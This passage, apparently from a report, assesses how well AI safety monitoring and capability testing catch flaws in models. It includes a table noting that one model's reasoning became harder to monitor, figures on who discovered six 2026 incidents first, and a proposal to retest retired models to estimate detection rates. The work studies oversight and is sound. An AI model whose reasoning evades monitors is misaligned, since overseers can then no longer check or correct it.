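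| Detection of unplanned flaws | Very little; one new monitor caught two of three past incidents | No public test |
| Results that hold for more capable models | No; reasoning became harder to monitor with Astra | No; METR's tasks are too short for the newest models |
| Shorter delays | No trend yet, with only four usable delays | No public record |
| Developers find failures first | No trend yet; developers were first in three of six cases | No public count |

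Accounts identify who noticed first in six of the 2026 incidents, and in three of those it was the developer. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Two of the developers' three discoveries also came from searches that began only after a victim had exposed another company's agents.

The capability column is emptier partly because missed abilities seldom cause an incident that anyone can date. Developers could fill some of the gaps by keeping old models and retesting them with new methods. Suppose a developer retests ten retired models and finds a dangerous ability in four of them, and the original tests had caught it in two. The original tests would have a detection rate of 50% on abilities that nobody planted, although that figure could be too high if the new methods also miss some. For the other two models, the detection delay would be the time between the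 original test and the later discovery.
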